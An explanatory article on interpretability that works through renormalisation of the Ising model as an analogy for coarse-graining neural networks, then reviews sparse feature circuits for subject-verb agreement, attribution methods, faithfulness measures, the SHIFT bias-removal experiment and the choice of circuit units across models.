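# Coarse-graining and renormalisation as methods for interpreting neural networks

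## What do coarse-graining and renormalisation mean?

Mechanistic interpretability research examines the computation inside a trained neural network to explain how it turns an input into an output. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps. Automatic training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Any explanation short enough for a person to follow therefore leaves out nearly all of the network, and the researcher has to decide what to leave out and what to put in its place.

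Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a system with one that has fewer variables but keeps the quantities of interest. For example, a thimble of water holds more molecules than any computer could follow, yet a few numbers such as temperature and pressure predict most of what the water will do. Renormalisation, also known as the renormalisation group (RG), is repeated coarse-graining and rescaling, with a record of how the interaction strengths change at each step. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose building interpretability tools on this method, so that users would know how much the omitted detail could matter. They do not claim that neural networks are renormalisable in physicists' strict sense. It is easier to judge how much of the method carries over after seeing it applied to a system simple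 enough to solve by hand.

### One scale at a time

Often a single round of averaging is enough. In flowing water, the random motions of individual molecules cancel out over any visible distance, so the ordinary equations of fluid flow apply. Wilson's Nobel lecture in physics, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (1982), deals with cases where such fluctuations do not cancel. One is the critical point of water, at a pressure of 218 atmospheres and one particular temperature, where water and steam become indistinguishable. The fluid turns milky as it fills with drops and bubbles of every size, from atomic to visible. A magnet also has a critical point, at the temperature above which it loses its magnetism. As the metal cools towards that temperature, the correlation length, the distance over which its atoms line up with one another, grows without limit.

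Lev Landau's older theory of magnets averages once over the atomic scale and treats everything larger as smooth. It predicts that just below the critical temperature, the magnetisation grows as the distance from that temperature raised to the power 1/2. Experiments give a power of about 1/3. The theory is wrong because fluctuations on every scale up to the correlation length contribute, and a single round of averaging misses most of them. Wilson integrated them out one scale at a time, starting with the smallest. Integrating out a variable means removing it by averaging over its possible values, so that its effect is absorbed into the remaining terms.

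*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts of a step besides the integrating out. The physicist rescales what is left so that the new, wider spacing counts as one unit again, then writes down the new couplings, which are numbers that each set the strength of one interaction. Each step also makes the cutoff coarser, where the cutoff is the finest level of detail that the description keeps. As the steps repeat, the couplings trace a path called the flow.

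### A chain of spins

The standard teaching example is the one-dimensional Ising model, a long row of tiny magnets, or spins. Each spin s is either up (+1) or down (−1) and interacts only with the spins next to it. The probability of a whole arrangement is proportional to

exp[K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …)],

so every neighbouring pair that agrees contributes a factor e^K and every pair that disagrees a factor e^(−K). The number K is the coupling. It equals the interaction energy divided by the temperature (in suitable units), so a large K means a cold, well-aligned chain. At K = 1, two neighbours agree about 88% of the time.

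Now integrate out every second spin, a procedure with the name decimation. The aim, as the course text *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) explains it, is to trade the chain for a shorter one with the same long-distance physics. Take s₂, which sits between s₁ and s₃. It appears in only two of the factors, so removing it means adding up two cases, s₂ up and s₂ down:

e^(K(s₁+s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁+s₃)).

If s₁ and s₃ agree, this comes to e^(2K) + e^(−2K), which at K = 1 is 7.52. If they disagree, it is 1 + 1 = 2. With the middle spin gone, then, agreement between the outer two still carries 3.76 times the weight of disagreement, exactly as if they interacted directly. A direct coupling K′ would favour agreement by a factor e^(2K′). Setting e^(2K′) = 3.76 gives K′ = 0.66, and for a general K the same matching gives K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K. (The function cosh x is the average of e^x and e^(−x).)

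Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, derive this rule from the same three-spin case, in a treatment they credit to the physicist Michael Nauenberg, and rearrange it into a neater form:

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

In a long chain, tanh K is the correlation between neighbouring spins, from 0 for unrelated spins to 1 for spins that always agree. The rule follows because the correlation across two links is the product of the correlations across each, and the single new link must reproduce that product. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so the coupling shrinks at every step.

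| Steps taken | Distance between surviving neighbours, in original sites | K | tanh K | How often surviving neighbours agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 79% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 51% |

After four steps one spin in sixteen is left, and the survivors are very nearly independent coin flips.

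Every average that involves only surviving spins is exactly the same in the shortened chain as in the full chain. So is the partition function, the sum of the weights of all arrangements, from which physicists calculate quantities such as the total energy. Matching the weights takes an overall constant as well as K′. MIT's *Position Space Renormalization Group*, a chapter of lecture notes, explains that this constant contains the removed spins' contribution to the free energy (minus the logarithm of the partition function, up to a factor of temperature).

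The short chain keeps no information about the individual removed spins. For example, no average over it gives the chance that s₂ agrees with s₁. Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, measured this loss with the relative entropy, which grows as one probability distribution departs from another. They compared the original chain with the coarse one, counting each removed spin as equally likely to be up or down. The loss rises with each step and then levels off. At K = 0.1 it levels off below 1% of its largest possible value, because the removed spins in such a weakly coupled chain were already close to independent coin flips. For strong coupling it approaches the maximum. The information lost by removing a variable therefore depends on how strongly it was coupled to the others.

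A fixed point is a set of couplings that a further step leaves unchanged. The chain has one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and another at K = ∞, where they are perfectly aligned at zero temperature. Repeated steps move any finite coupling, however large, away from K = ∞ and towards K = 0. When K is large, each step lowers it by only about 0.35 (half the natural logarithm of 2), so a chain that starts at K = 10 needs about 29 steps to get close to K = 0. By then, each surviving spin stands for about half a billion original ones. A one-dimensional chain at any temperature above zero is therefore disordered over long enough distances.

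A coupling is relevant if its effect on the chosen large-scale quantity grows under coarse-graining, and irrelevant if the effect shrinks. The two fixed points give examples of both. Close to K = 0, a small coupling is irrelevant because each step roughly squares it, from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001. Close to K = ∞, MIT's notes show that each step doubles the strength of a weak magnetic field that favours "up". Each step also multiplies the departure from perfect order, measured by e^(−K), by √2, so both are relevant there. Whether an interaction is relevant depends on where in the flow it is considered and which large-scale quantity is of interest.

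Singh and Singh repeat the calculation for a chain whose couplings alternate between two values, and for one whose couplings follow the irregular Fibonacci pattern, and find the same two kinds of fixed point. This is a simple case of universality, where systems that differ in their fine detail flow to one fixed point and share their large-scale behaviour. Universality is far more striking at critical points, where the exponents, like the 1/3 for the magnet, depend on little beyond the symmetry, the dimension and the range of the interactions. Physicists can therefore get the right exponents for a real material by studying a crude model such as Ising's, which also describes mixtures of two substances and a simple gas.

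### The same step on a grid

The chain is unusually kind. Put the spins on a square grid instead, four neighbours each, and integrate out every second spin in a checkerboard pattern. Each removed spin now leaves behind a weight that depends on its four former neighbours,

2 cosh[K(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)],

and only their total matters. Two up-spins side by side give the same total as two up-spins at opposite corners, so couplings between adjacent spins cannot reproduce the weight by themselves. The match requires couplings along the diagonals too, and, as MIT's *The Niemeijer–van Leeuwen Cumulant Approximation* shows, one more that joins all four spins at once. Starting from K = 0.5, the formulas that Erdmenger and colleagues give yield a nearest-neighbour coupling of 0.33, a diagonal one of 0.17 and a four-spin one of −0.05. The next step starts from all three and produces more, over longer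 distances, and the step after that more again.

An exact coarse-graining can still be useless. Here the surviving spins have exactly the right probabilities, but the list of couplings grows without end, and the new description soon becomes more complicated than the grid it replaced. It has lost locality, the property that interactions join only nearby variables or weaken quickly with distance.

To get a usable answer, the physicist has to shorten the list of couplings by hand, and the result depends on how. Lars Onsager's exact solution puts the critical point of the square grid at K = 0.441. If only the nearest-neighbour coupling is kept, K shrinks at every step, as it does in the chain, and there is no critical point. Erdmenger and colleagues compare two classic fixes. Humphrey Maris and Leo Kadanoff added the diagonal coupling to the nearest-neighbour one and got 0.507. Wilson kept both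 couplings, assumed they were weak, and got 0.398. A third method, in MIT's notes, deletes the troublesome links and doubles the strength of the others, which gives 0.305. The approximations are worse above the critical point, because the discarded couplings grow under coarse-graining there. In that region, Erdmenger and colleagues' relative entropy turns negative, which is impossible for a properly normalised relative entropy.

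The choice of variables matters as much as the choice of what to drop. Greenspan and colleagues point out that the critical Ising model can be described in two equivalent ways, as spins or as particles called fermions. A smoothing procedure that is local for the fermions is non-local for the spins. Coarse-graining a neural network probably depends on the choice of variables in a similar way, and the natural variables are much less clear for a network than for a magnet.

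### The parts of a neural network

The smallest unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The neuron's output for a given input to the network is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Researchers also call this vector the layer's activation.

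Language models are almost all transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token. A transformer layer has an attention module, made up of several attention heads, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the arrangement as a sum. The vector after any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs up to that point have added. This running total is the residual stream. The additive form is a great convenience for interpretability, because a researcher can ask what each part contributed and subtract it. (A normalisation step inside each layer spoils the sum a little, and researchers usually treat it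 as a simple rescaling.)

Early researchers hoped that single neurons would stand for single ideas. Some seem to, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers therefore moved to a looser unit, the feature, which is a direction or other variable inside a network that stands for some property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Barez and colleagues require that a feature's strength predict the presence of the property, and that changing that strength change the network's behaviour accordingly. They caution that a direction that passes both tests may be only one of several places where the network represents the same property.

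A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks fit them in by letting the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this overlap causes interference, meaning that reading off one feature also picks up part of any overlapping feature that happens to be active. In the smallest case, a network stores two features in one dimension, the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. When only one is present, its sign and size give it back perfectly, so the features clash only when both are present. If each appears in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, that happens in one input in ten thousand. The method works because the features are rare and a nonlinear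 readout can ignore values of the wrong sign. Shi and colleagues note that a purely linear readout leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained. Superposition certainly happens in small networks built to study it, but for large trained models Barez and colleagues still count it among the field's unproven hypotheses.

Finally, a circuit is a small set of network parts and connections that accounts for one behaviour. The parts may be whole attention heads or individual features. A well-known example is a pair of attention heads in successive layers that together continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For any one behaviour, almost all of the network lies outside the circuit.

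### Implicit and explicit renormalisation

A circuit is already a coarse description, with few variables and one behaviour preserved, but it has no account of scale. In a magnet, atoms have positions, so coarse-graining can remove short-distance detail first. The neurons in a layer have no positions. Chen and colleagues observe that they are interchangeable, because shuffling them along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Researchers therefore have to define which neurons count as nearby.

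Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two possible meanings of renormalisation for neural networks. Implicit renormalisation is coarse-graining that a network itself performs in training or use. Their clearest example is the diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Training gradually adds noise to clean images, which erases texture and edges first and overall composition last, and the network learns to reverse the process. Noise level plays the role of scale. Language models are a less clear example, in which topic or tone stays constant over long stretches of text while grammar changes from word to word. Explicit renormalisation is coarse-graining that an analyst applies to a trained network, for example by merging similar neurons or keeping only the directions along which the activations vary most. Another example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as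 a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary's size acts as a kind of resolution. A small dictionary may have one feature for "scientist", while a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing.

A network's implicit cutoff, the level at which it stops resolving detail, can differ from the explicit cutoff set by the analyst's tool. The tool may split features well past the implicit cutoff and report distinctions that the network never uses, or it may stop too early. Greenspan and colleagues want the explicit cutoff to respect the implicit one, which is sensible, but it assumes we can measure the implicit one. They conjecture that gaps in the spectrum of certain similarity measures indicate where it lies.

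Any kind of scheme must specify what counts as scale, what to discard, and which observable, or measurable quantity, to preserve. For the chain of spins, scale was distance along the row, every second spin was discarded, and all averages over the remaining spins were preserved. For a network, each of these choices is open to dispute. Scale could be the length of the text, the noise level, the number of features in a dictionary or the depth in the network, and Greenspan and colleagues suspect that the most natural scale, if one exists, combines several of these. The rescaling half of the step also has no obvious counterpart in a network. Physicists rescale lengths, but the numbers inside a network have no units, and Greenspan and colleagues say the principle that should replace length is still unknown.

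What to discard depends on the answer to the scale question and on knowing when to stop. Repeatedly decimating an Ising chain eventually leaves only independent random spins, whichever chain one starts with, so the result carries no information about the original. Greenspan and colleagues expect unlimited coarse-graining of a network to end in similar noise, so they stop at the scale of the observable. They also ask for an error budget, which limits how much the observable may change when the discarded parts vary. A scheme that stays within this budget has separation of scales, which any safety use of these methods would depend on.

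The observable is the easiest choice to make carelessly. Decimation preserved every average over the surviving spins but didn't guarantee correct answers about the removed ones. Interpretability researchers tend to choose a narrow observable, such as how often a model picks the right verb in one type of sentence. A coarse description that preserves that number perfectly may be badly wrong about everything else the model does.

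## How do sparse feature circuits isolate what drives a behaviour?

Subject-verb agreement is a good behaviour to study because the rule is simple but depends on the structure of the sentence. In "The secretaries near the car have", the verb has to match "secretaries", not the nearer noun "car". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) used this task to test a method for finding the parts of a model that drive a given behaviour. Earlier circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLPs, or of neurons. These are often polysemantic, so researchers could locate the important parts and still not know what they did. *Sparse Feature Circuits* built its circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead. The experiments used Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model with 70 million parameters, and the conference version (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) repeated much of the work on Gemma-2-2B,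 which has more than two billion.

### Features and error terms as parts of the network

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x).

Each v is a unit vector in the direction of one feature. Its coefficient f(x) measures how strongly that feature is active on the current input. This coefficient is never negative and nearly always zero. The vector b is constant, and ε(x) is the error term, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

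For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each attention module's output, each MLP's output, the residual stream after each layer and the token embeddings. The model's activations have 512 dimensions. Each autoencoder has 64 times as many features (32,768), of which 50 to 200 are usually active at once. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activation of the features. The second penalty keeps most features at zero but makes reconstruction less accurate, so some error always remains.

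The next step is to replace x in the network with the right-hand side of the equation. The error term makes the two sides equal, so the model's output doesn't change. The features are now variables in the computation, so a researcher can alter one and run the rest of the network to see what happens. Marks and colleagues treat the result as a graph. Its nodes are the features and error terms, each at one token position, and an edge joins two nodes when the first feeds into the second. Each error node is a 512-dimensional vector that nobody can interpret, but leaving it out would mean explaining a slightly different network from the one that produced the behaviour.

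### The effect of one node

To score the nodes, Marks and colleagues use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" (the clean input) and "The teachers" (the patch input). They also need a metric m, a single number that tracks the behaviour. Here it is log P("are") − log P("is"), which should be negative after "The teacher" and positive after "The teachers". The indirect effect of a node a is the change in m when the model runs on the clean input with a overwritten by its value from the patch input:

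IE(a) = m(clean input, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean input).

A feature that responds to plural nouns and pushes the model towards plural verbs will have a large positive effect. A feature with the same value on both inputs has an effect of exactly zero, however much the model depends on it. For example, the circuit will mostly leave out the features that make the model expect a verb. The circuit therefore explains the choice between "is" and "are", but not the processing that is the same for both sentences.

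Computing the indirect effect exactly takes one run of the model per node, and there are thousands of active nodes for each of several hundred sentence pairs. Attribution patching is a cheaper estimate:

IE(a) ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a, at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean).

The gradient is the rate at which m changes when a changes slightly. A single backward pass, which is also used in training, gives the gradient for every node, so the whole calculation needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

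The estimate assumes that m changes linearly with a from its clean value, so it goes wrong where m is nonlinear. Suppose m is constant until a reaches 1, then rises by one for each further unit of a. If a is 0 on the clean input and 3 on the patch input, the true effect is 2. But the gradient at a = 0 is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of zero and misses the node.

Integrated gradients fixes much of this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. Marks and colleagues use ten equally spaced points, which in the example are 3, 2.7, 2.4 and so on down to 0.3. The gradient is 1 at the seven points above 1 and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. This takes about ten times as many passes, and nodes that feed into one another need separate passes, so the number of passes also grows with the depth of the network.

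Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with the exact effects on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated those in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did much better. In bigger networks, attribution patching can fail altogether. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested it in *RelP* on a task in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.006 with the exact effects. Their alternative, relevance patching, holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their values for the current input during the backward pass. It reached a correlation of 0.956 for the same outputs and needs only one backward pass.

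### From scores to a circuit

Marks and colleagues average each node's score over the sentence pairs and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold, T_N, in absolute value. The weight of an edge from u to d is the effect on m of giving u its patch value while every node between u and d keeps its clean value, so only u's direct influence on d counts. They estimate this weight as the product of how fast m changes with d, how fast d changes with u when the nodes in between stay fixed, and the difference between u's patch and clean values. They keep the edges whose weight exceeds a second threshold, T_E.

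For the circuit described below, T_N was 0.1 and T_E was 0.01. The metric is a difference of logarithms, so a node at the threshold changes the odds between the two verbs by about 10%. The method does not determine these thresholds. Lowering them gives a larger circuit that accounts for more of the behaviour but is harder for a person to read. This is an explicit cutoff in the sense of the previous section, except that it sorts nodes by importance to one metric, not by scale.

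### Faithfulness and completeness

A list of high-scoring nodes might still not reproduce the behaviour, because each score comes from changing one node alone. The test is to ablate everything outside the circuit, which means overwriting it with a value that carries no information about the present input. Marks and colleagues use mean ablation. Each node outside the circuit takes its average value over the dataset at that token position, and since the dataset mixes singular and plural subjects, the average doesn't reveal which kind the present sentence has. (Zero is another possible value, and the choice can change the result.)

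Faithfulness is the share of the full network's performance that the circuit reproduces under this treatment:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m(M) is the average metric for the full model, m(C) is the average with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and m(∅) is the average with every node ablated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is the log probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. The full model scores 3.5, which means it favours the correct verb by about 33 to 1. The score is 2.0 (about 7 to 1) with only the circuit intact and 0.5 (about 1.6 to 1) with everything ablated. Faithfulness is then (2.0 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.5. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out nodes that lower m may score higher than the full model.

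A circuit is complete if it leaves out nothing that could produce the behaviour without it. Marks and colleagues measure completeness as the faithfulness of the circuit's complement, which is the full model with the circuit's nodes ablated, so the ideal value is 0. If the complement scores 0.8 on the invented scale, completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.1. This second measure is needed because a network can have two routes to the same answer. If a circuit contains only one of them, both the circuit and its complement could have a faithfulness of 1.

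Mean ablation is cruder than integrating out a spin, which adjusts the coupling between the spin's neighbours to compensate for its removal. In a feature circuit, the removed nodes become constants and the remaining connections keep their original strengths. Any effect that depended on those nodes varying between inputs is lost, and faithfulness measures how much this loss changes the chosen metric.

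### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M

The experiments use four sentence templates, with data adapted from earlier work on the same task.

| Template | Example input | Correct and wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
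| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

Marks and colleagues found the circuits on one set of sentences and tested them on another with different words. The early layers mostly process specific words, so nodes found there on the first set could not be expected to work on the second. The team therefore measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards. The scores show how well a circuit passes on and uses the subject's number, but they mostly don't test how the model reads that number from the word itself.

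Averaged over the templates, fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuits accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance. When Marks and colleagues applied the same procedure to neurons, they needed about 1,500 to account for half. In the completeness tests, ablating a few nodes from the feature circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task, while getting the same result with neurons required ablating hundreds.

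Some of that advantage comes from the error nodes. Each is a full 512-dimensional vector, so counting it as one node alongside single neurons biases the comparison in the feature circuit's favour, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. In their tests, removing the error nodes of the attention modules and MLPs did modest damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and capped the faithfulness that a circuit of any size could reach. The residual stream errors probably matter more because everything the layers pass forward goes through the residual stream, while an MLP's error affects only that MLP's contribution.

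The errors do this damage even though they make up only 1–15% of the variance in the activations, according to the 2024 version of the paper. (One attention module reaches 17% in the conference version.) Variance is a poor guide to importance. For each point in the network, Marks and colleagues replaced the activation with its reconstruction, without the error term, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. After the first layer, the reconstruction of the residual stream captures 92% of the variance, and using it raises the model's loss by 0.24. Three layers later, the reconstruction captures 96%, but using it raises the loss by 0.58, more than twice as much. A rise of 0.58 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls, on average, by a factor of about 1.8.

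The error nodes can't perform the task alone, though. Ablating the few most important features destroyed the behaviour even with every error node left in place. The features seem to carry the information about number, and the error nodes seem to carry something that later layers need in order to use it. These experiments don't show what that is.

Human raters found features much easier to interpret than neurons. The raters, volunteers from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, rated each unit's interpretability from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 33, and the neurons most important for agreement across a relative clause averaged 30. Random features averaged 53, and the features most important for the same task averaged 62. The raters were not a random sample of people, and Marks and colleagues noticed that they often overlooked grammatical roles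 such as "plural noun" and labelled features by topic.

### A circuit for sentences with a relative clause

Marks and colleagues took a closer look at sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has" and "The girls that the teacher sees have". They set the threshold high enough to leave 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand. Some of these nodes are error terms, which they labelled only by their position in the circuit.

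The circuit has two pathways, which both begin with features that respond to whether the subject is singular ("girl") or plural ("girls"). In the shorter pathway, these feed into features that raise the probability of any matching verb form, regardless of where the verb comes. The longer pathway takes account of sentence structure, with one set of features responding to the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase, at words such as "that", and another responding to its end. Attention in the later layers uses these features to move the subject's number to the last word of the clause, "sees", where the model predicts the main verb. There it strengthens the features that favour "has" or "have".

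The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") shares more than 85% of its features with this one, including many of those that respond to the boundaries. Linguists would class the two constructions as quite different, but Pythia-70M handles them in nearly the same way. The circuits for the simple template and for agreement within the relative clause overlap less, since no phrase comes between the noun and its verb. They contain little besides features that detect the subject's number and features that promote matching verbs.

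The faithfulness of the 86-node circuit is only 0.21. On the invented scale above, the model with only this circuit running would score 0.5 + 0.21 × 3 = 1.13 and favour the correct verb by about 3 to 1, where the full model favours it by 33 to 1. So the diagram describes a mechanism that contributes to the behaviour, but most of the model's confidence in the correct verb depends on nodes outside the circuit. Some of these may belong to the same two pathways and fall just below the threshold, while others may work in ways the diagram doesn't show. We can't tell which from the faithfulness score. Because nodes interact, the scores of two separate circuits needn't add up to the score of both together, so 0.21 doesn't mean that this circuit is responsible for 21% of the behaviour.

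It is also hard to reconcile with the headline result that fewer than 100 nodes account for most of the performance. That result is an average over the four templates, and this one is presumably among the harder ones. Here, the circuit a person can read differs from the circuit that accounts for the behaviour, and a reader who sees only the diagram could easily confuse the two.

### Using a circuit to edit a classifier

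A better test of an explanation is whether someone can use it. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. The training data had only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. On a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Their technique, SHIFT, finds the feature circuit behind the classifier, and a person then inspects each feature and ablates those that look irrelevant to the task. They judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant, such as one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women. Ablating them raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and cut the match with gender to 54.0%, close to chance.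 Retraining the classifier on the same biased data, with those features still ablated, raised accuracy to 93.1%, against 93.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Accuracy on the worst-performing group (such as male nurses) rose from 24.4% before ablation to 89.0% after retraining. Ablating random features had no effect, and ablating the 55 neurons most responsible for the bias, chosen using the balanced set, raised accuracy on profession to only 75.5%.

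This is stronger evidence than the agreement circuits provide, because it shows that the labels were accurate enough to act on. No one had to give the classifier examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession. The test is also easier to pass, since a person can remove the influence of gender without understanding the rest of the classifier.

Marks and colleagues also automated the search for behaviours. They grouped passages from a large text corpus by Pythia-70M's internal activity as it predicted the next word, then computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. Some groups combined several mechanisms. In one, the model always predicts the word "to". One feature promotes it after words that take an infinitive, as in "allowed to", and another promotes it after the object of a verb, as in "direct the user to". They say that evaluating the quality of thousands of such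 circuits remains an open problem.

### What happened in larger models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reran the agreement experiments on Pythia-70M with relevance patching in place of integrated gradients. They again needed about 100 features to recover most of the performance and about 1,500 neurons to recover half of it, and removing the residual-stream errors again did the most damage. They used the same model and autoencoders, so the results confirm the search procedure but are little evidence of whether other autoencoders would give the same features.

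The conference version reports a similar pattern in Gemma-2-2B, with a wider gap between features and neurons. Recovering most of the performance took about 500 feature nodes, while recovering half of it took about 50,000 neurons. The relative-clause circuit had the same two pathways as Pythia-70M's, plus a new type of feature that stays active from a noun to the end of its phrase and encodes whether the noun is singular or plural. At the same faithfulness of 0.21, the circuit had 223 nodes, compared with 86 in Pythia-70M's. Circuits for even this simple behaviour seem to get harder to read as models grow.

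Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied the method to a more complicated behaviour in Gemma-1 2B, which has 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They studied prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", where the model has to infer the task from the examples. The original method did not work without changes. They had to group the tokens by role (inputs, arrows, outputs and so on) and add up each feature's effect within a group. They also had to score every example after the first, because scoring only the last answer favoured the parts of the model that copy from earlier text.

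With these changes they found two families of features. Task-detection features become active where a just-completed example shows what the task is. Task-execution features become active mostly on the arrow, just before the answer. Disabling the first family also disabled the second, which is good evidence that the first drives the second. The result depends on a researcher first deciding which tokens play the same role, and free text provides no guide for that decision.

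SHIFT also works in larger models, but its advantage over concept bottleneck probing, a simpler method, shrinks and then disappears on accuracy for the worst-served group. Concept bottleneck probing gives the classifier only a text's similarity to a list of 20 keywords such as "hospital" and "tenure". SHIFT with retraining beat it by 21 points for that group on Pythia-70M and by 6 points on Gemma-2-2B. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to Gemma-2-9B, where SHIFT reached 67.9% before retraining and 90.3% after, against 91.5% for concept bottleneck probing. SHIFT was still slightly ahead on overall accuracy, at 96.0% against 94.7%. The circuit search scales tolerably well, taking about 15 minutes on Gemma-2-9B. Yin and colleagues' own method, which replaces the interventions with a statistical regression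 on recorded activations, took under two minutes and performed about as well.

The comparison between features and neurons has changed most. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same agreement benchmark on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly matching circuits of features. Much of the old gap closed because Arora and colleagues measured the neurons' own activations, whereas Marks and colleagues had measured each MLP's output, after it has mixed its neurons together. Using relevance patching to choose the neurons closed the rest.

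*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) finds a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters. Ten neurons at the subject amplify the signal for its number (singular or plural), the head moves that signal to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there adjust the choice of verb. On templated sentences, ablating the circuit removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number moved the preference 83% of the way to the opposite verb. The figures for natural sentences from Wikipedia were 73% and 82%, so the circuit isn't just a product of the templates. Yao and colleagues picked some of the neurons by hand and don't regard the circuit as the complete mechanism,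 since a second attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the subject's number.

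## Which units should a circuit be made of?

Researchers have described the circuit for subject-verb agreement as about 100 sparse autoencoder features, as 200 neurons, and as 18 neurons with one attention head. Those counts come from three different models, but they would differ even within a single model, because a circuit's size and contents depend on what counts as a node. Coarse nodes give a circuit small enough to draw on a page, but each node may do many unrelated jobs. Finer nodes can separate those jobs but may produce a circuit with thousands of parts.

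In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built circuits from three kinds of unit in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Another option is to train a new network with very few connections, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

| Unit | What one node is | How many nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Component | An attention head or a whole MLP block | 234 in Gemma-2-2B |
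| Neuron | One neuron inside an MLP block | 239,616 in Gemma-2-2B |
| SAE feature | One dictionary entry for the residual stream after one layer | 425,984 in Gemma-2-2B, or 1,703,936 with larger dictionaries |
| Node in a weight-sparse network | One neuron, one attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream | Thousands per layer, in a specially trained network |

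Only MLP blocks have neurons in this sense, so a circuit of neurons leaves out whatever the attention heads do.

### Whole components or single neurons

Li and Subramani asked that a circuit be consistent and specific as well as faithful. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur from one example of a task to the next, and specific if ablating it harms its own task more than other tasks. They used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, naming the person who receives an object in a sentence, picking an object's colour from a list, and answering an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They used five models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, each with between two and four billion parameters.

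They scored every node on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these single-example circuits. Reuse is the average share of a single-example circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, the top 10% is 70 components, so a reuse of 88.6% would mean that, on average, about 62 of them belong to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a task's circuit to zero and recorded the fall in accuracy on that task, then subtracted the average fall on the same task when they zeroed each of the other five tasks' circuits. A difference near zero means that zeroing the other circuits reduces accuracy about as much, on average, as zeroing the task's own.

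They ran everything with two attribution methods. One was relevance patching. The other, EAP-IG, is a version of integrated gradients.

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
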